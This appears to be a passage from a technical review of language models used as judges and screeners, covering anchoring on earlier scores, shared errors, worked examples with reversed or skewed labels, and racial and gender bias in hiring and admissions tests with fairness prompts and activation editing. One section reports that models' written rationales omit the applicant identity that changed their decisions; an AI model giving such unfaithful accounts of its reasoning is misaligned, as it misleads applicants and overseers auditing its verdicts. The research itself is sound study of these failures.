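The size of the earlier score didn't always matter, although the name "anchoring" suggests that the new score moves towards it. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 dropped from 93% to almost zero whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about a quarter of a point. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number, because the two always appeared together.

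The shift may be rational, since the models had no information showing that the earlier scores were random, and a real earlier score would be some evidence of quality. But it is a problem for an operator who wants an independent second opinion. If an applicant's file mentions last year's rejection, the new score may partly repeat the old decision.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found the same dependence in 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. An older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when the prompt left out the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the cases the classifier had got right, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. The verdicts moved towards whichever wrong label the prompt contained, so a stricter threshold can't explain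 these results.

A warning to disregard the earlier judgment worked on these cases, where accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. The warning failed on the summary, where the score fell by 0.46 points with it and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis of the summary increased the drop to 0.63 points. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is simpler than adding any of these instructions, and it removes the problem.

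### Different judges with the same errors

Some of these faults might come from the way language models produce verdicts, for example when a rationale commits the model to a mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), compares low-cost language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model reads a text and a set of criteria and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing reasons. All the models received the same criteria for 5,003 judgments that people had already made, on material including student essays, chemistry answers and dialogues.

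The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

Rao and Callison-Burch then collected Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of material with graded scales, 84 in all. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these items, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. To estimate how much of this was coincidence, they checked how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. That rate predicted 50.3% by coincidence. For the Decider's confident errors, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the error, compared with a predicted 47.9%.

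Judges that write out reasons and judges that write none made overlapping errors, which suggests that most of these errors come from something the judges share rather than from writing out reasons. One possible cause is the rubric. The human raters worked from each collection's original instructions, while the judges received the researchers' version, which may have left out conventions that the raters followed. Jev and the language models scored lower than the raters on six of the seven sets. On essays by English learners, the raters put 36% of their scores in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4% there.

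Similar training data or the human labels could also produce shared errors. Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several raters, and 62 of these were on items where the raters disagreed.

The Decider's results on the essays complicate the first explanation. It matched the human score exactly 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched one another (51.4%), while the three language models matched it 14% to 30% of the time. The Decider had the same criteria as the other models, so the wording of the criteria can't have made good scoring impossible. It is a version of a Qwen model that Perplexity fine-tuned for this kind of task, but the study couldn't establish why it scored the essays so well.

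The shared errors limit what an operator gains from asking a second model. Sending the decision models' uncertain cases to a cheap language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the cutoff for uncertainty was chosen in hindsight. Taking the median verdict of several judges never reliably beat the best one. If the rubric omits a convention, adding that convention should help more than adding a judge, but nobody has tested this on this material. Rao and Callison-Burch propose judging the essays again with clearer level descriptions and a sample essay for each level.

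### Checking a rubric item by item

A rubric reliably provides explicit criteria and a result that people can check item by item. An applicant or a manager can dispute "SQL: absent" by pointing to a line in the résumé, which is impossible with an unexplained score of 70 out of 100. The item labels that four models gave in the résumé experiments by Roy and colleagues show how much these checks matter.

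All four models reliably detected when the researchers added preferred qualifications to a résumé. When the researchers removed three required ones, detection rates ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. A model that misses a removal credits the applicant with a skill that the résumé no longer shows. In the worked example, missing B's lack of SQL would raise B's score from 8 to a perfect 10, ahead of A's 9, even though the arithmetic would be correct.

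A yes-or-no screen would have hidden the problem. For the backend job, MiniMax-M3 still shortlisted the résumé every time after the three removals, although its average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. With item labels, an employer can find this kind of error by checking whether deleting a qualification changes its label, but the rubric doesn't ensure that the model will change it.

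## Experiments on worked examples in the prompt

An employer who can't put a standard into words can still show it by adding a few past applications, and the decisions on them, to the prompt. The experiments on function vectors showed that such examples select one task over another inside the model. It is less clear that a model learns from them which applications a particular employer would accept.

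### Examples with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, put 16 labelled examples in each prompt and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models, with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets that included sentiment, hate speech and multiple-choice questions. Random labels lowered nearly all the models' scores by five points or less, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

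Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the models tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format, and that the model learns the rule linking texts to labels in training. On this view, examples change little more than the shape of the output.

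But random labels are a mild test, because in a yes-or-no task about half of them are right by chance. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label instead. Small models' accuracy barely changed, which means they largely ignored the reversed labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a large model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had mostly picked up the reversed rule and applied it to new cases. Large models could also do the task when the labels were "foo" and "bar", whose meanings they could learn only from the examples.

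Training a model to follow instructions can weaken its ability to learn reversed labels from examples in the prompt. When the examples had reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, measured against the correct labels, fell to as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction training, never scored below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that one kind of fine-tuning restores the ability on some tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning handles reversed labels much better than examples alone.

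More recent small models can fail to follow either rule consistently. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B eight labelled film reviews. Its accuracy on new reviews was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with reversed ones. With reversed labels, it followed the examples about half the time, so its verdicts were useless under either rule. The paper's headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because it counts only verdicts that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.

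Models learn reversed labels more easily on some tasks than on others. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with just over a billion weights learned reversed labels on tasks about the content of a supplied text. One plausible reason is that training fixes the meaning of "positive" very firmly. It can't have fixed the meaning of "suitable for this team" as firmly, so an employer's own standard may be easier to convey than a reversed meaning for an ordinary English word.

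### The balance of yes and no

Examples also suggest how often each verdict occurs, whether or not the operator intends this. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) measured the effect on a judge, Llama-3.1-8B, that checked answers to questions about videos. The judge didn't see the videos. It compared each answer with a reference answer and gave "yes" or "no", whichever had the higher logit.

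The judge's prompt contained four worked examples, and the number marked yes varied. On each of two datasets, the judge assessed the same 200 answers with every set of examples. Two people labelled these answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a language model settled their disagreements. On the NExT-QA dataset, 56.5% of the answers were acceptable according to these consensus labels. The last two columns of the table show the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c from signal detection theory, calculated for this report from the error counts, with the consensus labels treated as correct.

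| Examples marked yes and no | Answers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set A) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set B) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.84 | −1.12 |

With three yes examples, the judge accepted about 30 percentage points more answers than people did. Its d′ stayed within the range of the other sets, so it told right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did with those sets. Only c moved far, which means its threshold for saying yes was much lower. On the other dataset, MSVD-QA, the judge accepted 83.0% of answers with the same examples, compared with 63.5% for the consensus and 61.5% to 66.0% with the other sets.

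Three "no" examples didn't produce a matching fall. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", so "yes" examples strengthen that lean while "no" examples only cancel it. This explanation doesn't fit the NExT-QA results very well, because the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did when the examples were balanced. The study didn't record the logits, which would have shown whether the "no" examples moved the judge closer to rejecting.

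The evidence for the effect of balance is also weak. Each skew was tested with only one set of four examples, so something else about those examples could have caused the effect. The set with three yes examples also had more questions about timing and fewer about causes than the other sets. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the judge's acceptance rate differs by only about nine points between types of question. But that figure is for the questions being judged, not those in the examples.

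The results with a single example give some independent support. The judge's acceptance rate was 5 to 7 percentage points higher when the example was a yes than when it was a no, but the model that wrote the answers also received these examples, which may have changed its answers. The judge is small by current standards and agreed only modestly with people under any prompt, so a stronger judge might be less affected by the example.

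The effect is more extreme when every example has the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six small models on labelling descriptions as "dog" or "cat" after eight examples. When every example was labelled "cat", the models labelled at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when one of the eight examples was labelled "dog", but none when all eight were labelled "cat".

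In one of the models, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers' activations almost every time, before later layers overrode it. The model still recognized a dog, but the examples changed what it did with that result. These models had no instruction training. In one that did, using the normal chat format cut the gap to 18 points. The collapse is also partly reasonable, because eight identical labels are good evidence that the answer is always the same. An employer whose prompt includes five excellent employees as examples and no rejected applicants supplies the same kind of evidence.

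### Differences between draws of examples

Even without a deliberate skew, results can depend on which examples the operator picks. Ahmad and colleagues drew five sets of examples at random. With one example per prompt, the share of answers the judge accepted ranged from 53% to 71% across the five draws on NExT-QA, and varied by about 14 points on MSVD-QA. This share is only the judge's acceptance rate, although papers on video models often report it as the model's accuracy. Some of the variation came from the model that wrote the answers.

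In the first draw, adding an example raised the score by 16 points over a prompt with none, but the average gain over the five draws was 5.9 points. The standard deviation between draws was 6.8 points, so the average is uncertain by about 3 points and the true gain could be zero. Scores varied less for prompts with four examples, with a spread of 4.2 points on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA when the set with three yes examples is left out.

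A much broader comparison found no general benefit from adding examples. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) examined when a language model can replace one human annotator on a panel of three. A model passes if replacing a human label with the model's raises disagreement on the panel by no more than about 10%. The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets, in 201 combinations. Models passed in 37.3% of the combinations with no examples and in 35.3% with examples.

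Adding examples improved some results and worsened others, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 13 of 20 datasets without examples and 16 with them, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 7 of 17 to 5. An operator therefore can't assume that examples help and has to test the prompt with and without them.

### Examples that tell the model something new

Examples help more when they give the model information about the case that it couldn't have worked out for itself. Judging search results is a good test of this, because people have to decide how relevant each document is to a query, and written guidelines leave many borderline cases open. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 16 documents for each query, already graded by trained assessors. The model used these examples to write short programs, which then graded all the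 other documents.

On three collections, the 16 labels raised the programs' agreement with the assessors by 0.096 to 0.166 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models that graded the documents directly gained less from the same labels, by 0.035 to 0.107. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained nothing on two other collections, one of them about COVID-19 research.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. More than half of the programs' gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labels for the top three search results had almost no effect, probably because they didn't cover all the grades. But picking one document per grade requires knowing the grades, so an operator who has to choose documents before anyone grades them may gain less.

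One query asks for an example of what a family advocate does. Without labels, the programs gave a good grade mainly to passages that named family or parent advocates. The labelled examples included passages about victim advocates and nurse advocates with a good grade, and the programs written from them also accepted other advocates who work with families or children. The examples changed the decision rule by adding a kind of evidence that hadn't counted before. However skilled the model was, it could not have known without them that these assessors read the query so broadly.

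In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) test this explanation more directly, using definitions instead of worked examples. They asked 13 models whether requests were safe, and wrote 194 of the requests around slang and events from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to know. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.06 on average. Explanations did not consistently help on a second dataset with regional terms in four languages, probably because most of the models already knew the terms. Irrelevant explanations did not hurt performance.

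The same judges seldom changed their verdicts when the prompt's definition of safety contradicted what they had learned in training. This seems at odds with the earlier result of Weng and colleagues, whose judges did respond when a strict policy became lenient. Moving a familiar threshold may be easier for a model than labeling as unsafe something it normally labels harmless. The limit resembles the trouble instruction-trained models have with reversed labels. It suggests that new information works better when it fills a gap in the model's training than when it contradicts that training.

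Privacy verdicts also can't be determined from the text of a case alone, because what counts as a leak depends on people's expectations. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 human judgments, with written reasons, of messages that AI agents had drafted. Showing judge models what people had said about reference responses to the same request made the models' verdicts on new responses more reliable, both on leaks and on omitted information.

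An employer rarely has human judgments of the applicant being screened. The closest substitute is a set of past judgments for the same job, including borderline cases, which could show whether the team accepts open-source work in place of paid experience. A generic example of a strong résumé mostly repeats information the model already has.

### The right verdict for the right reason

A model can agree with people about a document while relying on the wrong part of it. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, looked for this in Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted every passage relevant to a query. They first asked three models whether each article was relevant, yes or no, without giving them examples. Llama-3.1-8B accepted at least 90% of the relevant articles but correctly rejected only 30% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly.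 GPT-4.1-mini rejected 78% to 80% of those irrelevant articles but accepted only 61% to 72% of the relevant ones.

In a separate request with six worked examples, the models had to copy out the relevant passages from articles that people had judged relevant. On one of the two collections, Llama-3.1-8B returned more than half of the article in 81% of cases with one set of examples. Depending on the examples, 58% to 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini selected on the same collection was text that people had highlighted. Both models did worse when the relevant material was scattered through the article, and precision tended to drop when only a small part of a long article was relevant. A résumé that mentions SQL in one line is a similar case.

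The choice of examples made a large difference on the hardest articles, where neither of these models had done well. Saha and colleagues gave those articles to GPT-4o-mini with examples in which the relevant passage was a small share of the article, and 34% of the text it selected was relevant on one collection and 29% on the other. With examples in which the passage was a large share, the figures were 16% and 13%. The format and number of examples were the same, so the choice of examples affected how selective the model was.

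However, the yes-or-no verdicts came from a different prompt, so a model that copies out the wrong passage may still have based its verdict on the right one, or the reverse. To find out what a verdict is based on, a tester has to delete the highlighted passage and see whether the verdict changes.

### Testing a set of examples

Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts in the examples, because a skew towards yes can inflate the pass rate. Balanced examples are a sensible starting point, but they can also mislead when few cases deserve a yes. In one collection that Agichtein and colleagues used, only 3.5% of the documents were relevant, but more than half of the 16 labelled examples were. Small classifiers trained on those examples marked far too many documents as relevant. A prompted model might not make the same mistake, but an employer who shortlists one applicant in 20 should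 compare the model's pass rate with human decisions on a sample of real applications. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 cases, each with at least three human labels, were often enough for their replacement test.

The employer should also repeat the test with several random draws of examples and include a prompt with no examples. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using at least four draws and reporting the average and standard deviation of the results. If the results differ between draws by more than the average gain from adding examples, choosing the best draw may be little better than choosing one at random.

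Neither precaution shows whether the model has learned the employer's rule. To find out, the employer can change the label on an example and see which verdicts change. Reversing every label would show whether the examples affect the verdicts at all, but testing one convention is more useful. Suppose the prompt includes a résumé whose only backend experience is open-source work. The employer runs the same new applicants twice, with that example marked no and then yes. Changing the label also changes the ratio of yes to no examples, which could shift verdicts for all applicants, so the new applicants should include some with only open-source work and some with paid experience.

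Suppose changing the answer from no to yes raises the log-odds of a yes from −1.0 to 0.8 for applicants with only open-source work, and from 0.2 to 0.3 for the others. The rise of 0.1 among the others shows that the judge became slightly more lenient in general. Subtracting it from the 1.8 rise in the open-source group leaves 1.7 as the effect of the convention about open-source work. If both groups had risen by 1.8, the example would have made the judge more lenient without teaching it anything about open-source work. If the log-odds had not changed for either group, the employer would do better to write the convention into the rubric and run the test again.

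## Hiring and admissions tests: instructions to be fair compared with edits inside the model

An employer who wants a language model to ignore race and sex when screening applicants can instruct it to in one sentence, and a paired test can measure whether the instruction works. Researchers have run many such tests on job and university applications. Some have also tried *activation editing*, which changes the model's internal activations while it runs.

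### Short invented scenarios

The early results favoured instructions. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or a job offer. Each scenario was a paragraph about one person, and a yes was always good for that person. The researchers varied age, race and gender, either by stating all three or by giving an age and a name that suggested race and gender, and recorded the probability of a yes.

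The discrimination score is the difference in the log-odds of a yes between a given group and 60-year-old white men. A score of 1 means that if a 60-year-old white man has a 50% chance of a yes, a member of the other group has a 73% chance. With no special instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60.

Two of the added instructions worked especially well. One said that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. The other said that the full profile appeared only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to imagine the profile without those characteristics and decide as it would have then. Under these instructions, the average score was about 0.15, which turns a 50% chance into about 54%, and the decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

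The instructions to be fair made the model's verdicts depend less on who the person was. They did not just make the model stricter or more lenient, since that would have left the differences in log-odds unchanged. This is evidence against the claim that prompts change only the form of the output.

The high correlation is less reassuring than it seems, because an instruction that halved the influence of every fact, including the relevant ones, would halve the discrimination score and leave the correlation at 1. The scenarios also had no right answers, so nobody could check whether the decisions had improved. Rewriting the scenarios in another style, such as an emotional one or a formal list, changed the score about as much as switching between instructions did.

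### Real résumés and a named employer

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether this success carries over to a more realistic hiring process. They took real information technology résumés and added names and pronouns suggesting that the applicant was Black or White and male or female. They tested eight models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3.

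Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, said it was "really really important" that demographic characteristics play no part, and prohibited both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest was a several-paragraph statement on fairness in hiring.

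When the prompt didn't include any information about the employer, the models' interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by two percentage points or less, averaged over the four instructions. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap grew in every model they tested. The table shows the interview rate for Black applicants minus the rate for White applicants with the same résumés, in percentage points.

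| Instruction | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma-3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal reminder | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 14.4 | 12.6 |
| "Really really important" | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 7.2 |
| Long fairness statement | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| Average | 8.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 10.3 |

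The two 27B Gemma models had smaller average gaps, of about 2 and 4 points. Women also did better than men with the same résumés, usually by a smaller margin. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages on Meta's page about people from varied backgrounds, and they also appeared with a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

No instruction worked best for every model. The legal reminder left GPT-4o with a gap of only 1.3 points, but it left Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemma-3 12B with their largest gaps. With a little over 100 résumés per test, some of this variation is chance. The difference for Mistral is harder to dismiss. Under the legal reminder, a Black applicant's odds of an interview were 1.87 times a White applicant's, compared with 1.20 times under the "really really important" wording. Mistral selected about a third of the applicants for interviews in both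 cases (37% and 32%), so a change in strictness can't explain much of the difference. The wording of an instruction can thus change the decision rule even in a realistic prompt, though here it didn't remove the bias.

The instructions were not enough to eliminate the gaps. Every prompt included some instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would have been without one.

The evidence that the company details created the bias is also less clear than Karvonen and Marks suggest. Without those details, Mistral accepted 87% of applicants, which left few close enough to the borderline for a name to decide the outcome. With Meta's description it accepted 40%, and an existing preference could have become visible once more applicants were borderline. But this can't be the whole explanation. When the company details were added under the "really really important" wording, GPT-4o's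 gap between Black and White applicants rose from half a point to 7 points, while its acceptance rate fell only from 69% to 61%.

### Bias scores and acceptance rates

An approval rate can also distort the comparison in the other direction, by making an instruction seem to remove bias when it hasn't. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, short profiles of invented applicants to American universities. Each profile contained a grade average, the number of campus clubs and recommendation letters, and a name.

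They tested each set of qualifications with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name and recorded each decision as 1 for yes or 0 for no. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100, so it is zero if the name never changes a decision. Without a fairness instruction, Gemma scored 13.54 and admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

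The table shows what happened when Nguyen and Tan added a sentence about fairness. The acceptance rates follow from the changes they report.

| Added sentence | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: accepted | LLaMA: bias score | LLaMA: accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.54 | 55% | 14.20 | 52% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.60 | 30% | 0.87 | 99% |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | 42% | 0.05 | 99.9% |
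| Affirmative action should have no bearing | 0.00 | 0% | 16.52 | 80% |
| It is very important that race has no influence | 5.49 | 4% | 0.00 | 100% |
| The same, with "very" four times | 0.12 | 0.2% | 0.00 | 100% |

Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score by 45%, and applicants' names decided more cases than before. We can't tell from yes-or-no answers whether the model gave names more weight or whether its stricter threshold fell where more applicants were borderline.

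The sentence about affirmative action brought Gemma's bias score to zero because Gemma then rejected every applicant. LLaMA reached zero by accepting them all. A bias score therefore means little without the acceptance rate.

Scores just above zero can mislead in the same way. With one "very", Gemma's score fell by more than half, to 5.49, but it accepted only 4% of applicants. A profile that Gemma accepts under all four names adds nothing to the score. For the score to reach 5.49 with so few acceptances, most of them must have gone to profiles that Gemma rejected under at least one other name, so the acceptances still depended heavily on the name.

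These are very small models, and Nguyen and Tan deliberately chose prompt formats in which the models showed a bias, so the results don't estimate how often instructions fail. The models also had trouble following instructions in general. For example, the prompt told Gemma that the university admitted only 1% of applicants, but Gemma admitted 55%.

### Applicants without names

If a model can't reliably ignore an applicant's name, the employer can delete it. This works better than telling the model to ignore the name, but it removes only the most obvious cue, and the rest of the résumé contains others.

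Karvonen and Marks tested the effect of college affiliation by removing applicants' names and adding a line about membership of a college's alumni network. With Meta's description in the prompt, four open models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are White. The gap was 2 to 8 points on average. College names also suggest prestige and location, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. Better evidence that they did is that removing their internal record of race also removed most of the gap, as described below.

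Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested subtler clues on 18 models. They wrote a résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. For example, one applicant might speak Mandarin and build computers, while another might speak Malay and bake. From these details, the tested models identified ethnicity and gender with F1 scores of at least 0.93 and 0.91 respectively, and human volunteers did as well or nearly as well.

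Versions whose clues suggested Chinese or Caucasian men usually ranked highest, and those that suggested Malay or Indian women ranked at or near the bottom. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black and female applicants, while Gemma 2B favoured applicants with White names, so an employer can't assume that bias always favours the same groups.

Tan and colleagues treat all these details as irrelevant to the jobs. That is debatable for languages, since an employer in Singapore may value Mandarin without listing it as a requirement, and a model may have learned this. Removing the languages left one model barely able to identify ethnicity (its F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.13), but an employer cannot always remove them, because they are a real qualification for some jobs.

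An applicant's name can also influence a hiring decision before anyone deletes it. Some employers have one model summarise each résumé and then let a person or a second model decide from the summary. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million such summaries with four models, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The researchers instructed the models to use neutral references such as "they", and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name.

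Changing the name left the facts largely the same and barely affected average length and tone. The differences were in the evaluative sentence, mostly in a few extreme cases. When another model made hiring judgments from the summaries, these differences made its verdicts less stable, but no group consistently gained. An audit that compares average acceptance rates between groups could therefore miss that some applicants would have received a different verdict under another name. This gives employers who split screening into a note-taking step and a deciding step another reason to remove the name before the first step.

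This kind of instability may have nothing to do with race or sex. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied *embedding models*, which turn texts into lists of numbers and can rank résumés by their similarity to a job posting. Changing the name to one associated with another race or gender pushed a résumé out of the top five nearly half the time, but a few typing errors or lost line breaks sometimes had as large an effect. A paired test should therefore include trivial edits as a control. If they change the verdict as much as the names do, the screener is unreliable, and a fairness instruction is the wrong remedy.

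### Asking for reasons

Many people also hope that making a model justify its decision will make the decision fairer. In the tests by Karvonen and Marks, this seemed to work at first. When the prompt included Meta's description and the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the average race gaps of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o were between 0 and 4 points.

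The researchers then added a paragraph that called the job highly competitive and told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The gaps returned, averaging 5 to 8 points. Approval rates again explain part of the pattern, because a more lenient model has fewer borderline cases. Asking for reasons had raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 59% to 80%. The models followed the 10% limit only loosely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accepted about 62% of applicants, while GPT-4o accepted between 9% and 28%, depending on the fairness instruction.

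As in the hint experiments, the stated reasons left out something that had changed the decision. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no rationale that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning on 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the applicant's identity, and found no mention there either. In one pair of identical résumés, each rationale looks reasonable by itself. The model accepted "Tamika Williams" because the skills from a military career were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker" partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

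Two other studies give little reason to expect that asking a model for a rationale will make its decisions fairer. Tan and colleagues ran every comparison with and without asking the model to explain itself in two or three sentences before deciding. With the request, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points when the models compared two résumés, and from 6.3 to 7.2 when they scored résumés separately. Some models improved and others got worse, and no test found a statistically significant shift in either direction. These results suggest that asking for reasons doesn't reliably help, but they don't show that it does harm.

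Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked the models for reasons, added a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, or did both. Neither change consistently reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons made the models hire 15% to 40% fewer people, the opposite of its effect on GPT-4o in the Meta test. They measured bias by statistical significance rather than the size of the gap, so their results can't show whether an instruction made a large gap somewhat smaller. Most of these models were more willing to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, so a test of one output may miss a bias in another.

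### Editing the activations

A model can be instructed not to use information about race or sex, whereas activation editing is meant to remove that information while the model is running. Karvonen and Marks used a version called affine concept editing.

The researchers first run the model on many short texts about people who differ in race and record the activations in each layer. Next they average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction u of length 1, along which the two groups differ. They then find the midpoint b between the two averages along that direction. Finally, when the model reads a real résumé, they replace each activation v with

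$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction. The formula changes that position to b and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the group averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1). The direction between the averages is (1, 0), and their midpoint along it is 2. If one applicant's activation is (2.7, 5) and another's is (1.2, 5), both become (2, 5), so the rest of the network receives the same activation for both applicants. The method would also erase a relevant fact if the model stored it along the same direction.

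Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in every layer and at every token. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero had damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they failed to give valid answers. They took the directions from short invented scenarios like those of Tamkin and colleagues and applied them to real résumés, so the edits had to work on text quite unlike the scenarios.

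The edits worked much better than the instructions. In the four open models tested, gaps with the edits, averaged over the four instructions, were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5 points. This was true with Meta's description, with General Motors' description and the top-10% limit, and for the résumés with college names.

Those averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. With Meta's description, Mistral's race gap after editing was 3.2 points in favour of White applicants under one instruction and 1.8 points in favour of Black applicants under another. The largest single gap after editing was 5.4 points, for gender in Gemma-3 12B. But before editing, all four of Mistral's race gaps were in the same direction, and three were 13 points or more.

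The edited models still accepted some applicants and rejected others, but the edits moved the threshold. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of each afterwards. Mistral's acceptance rate for Black applicants fell to roughly the rate for White applicants, about a third. An employer who edits a model would therefore have to set the cutoff again.

The edits also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general ability, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The study didn't test whether the edited models still picked the better applicants.

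Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They searched every layer of Gemma 2B for a *race subspace*, a set of 500 directions where replacing one applicant's values with another's had the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. They then edited only the layer where these swaps worked best. Replacing the values with an average over all races cut the bias score in admissions from 13.54 to 5.75 while raising the acceptance rate by only 5 points. In hiring, the score fell from 8.55 to 5.31. Deleting the subspace worked even better in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject every applicant.

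The subspace from admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but the method failed when the layout changed. When the profile appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. In LLaMA, the method reduced bias in admissions by about a third and failed in hiring. These failures may be compatible with the success of Karvonen and Marks, whose later study used larger models, far fewer directions and every layer. Until someone tests these differences separately, an operator should assume that an edit, like an instruction, needs retesting whenever the prompt's format changes.

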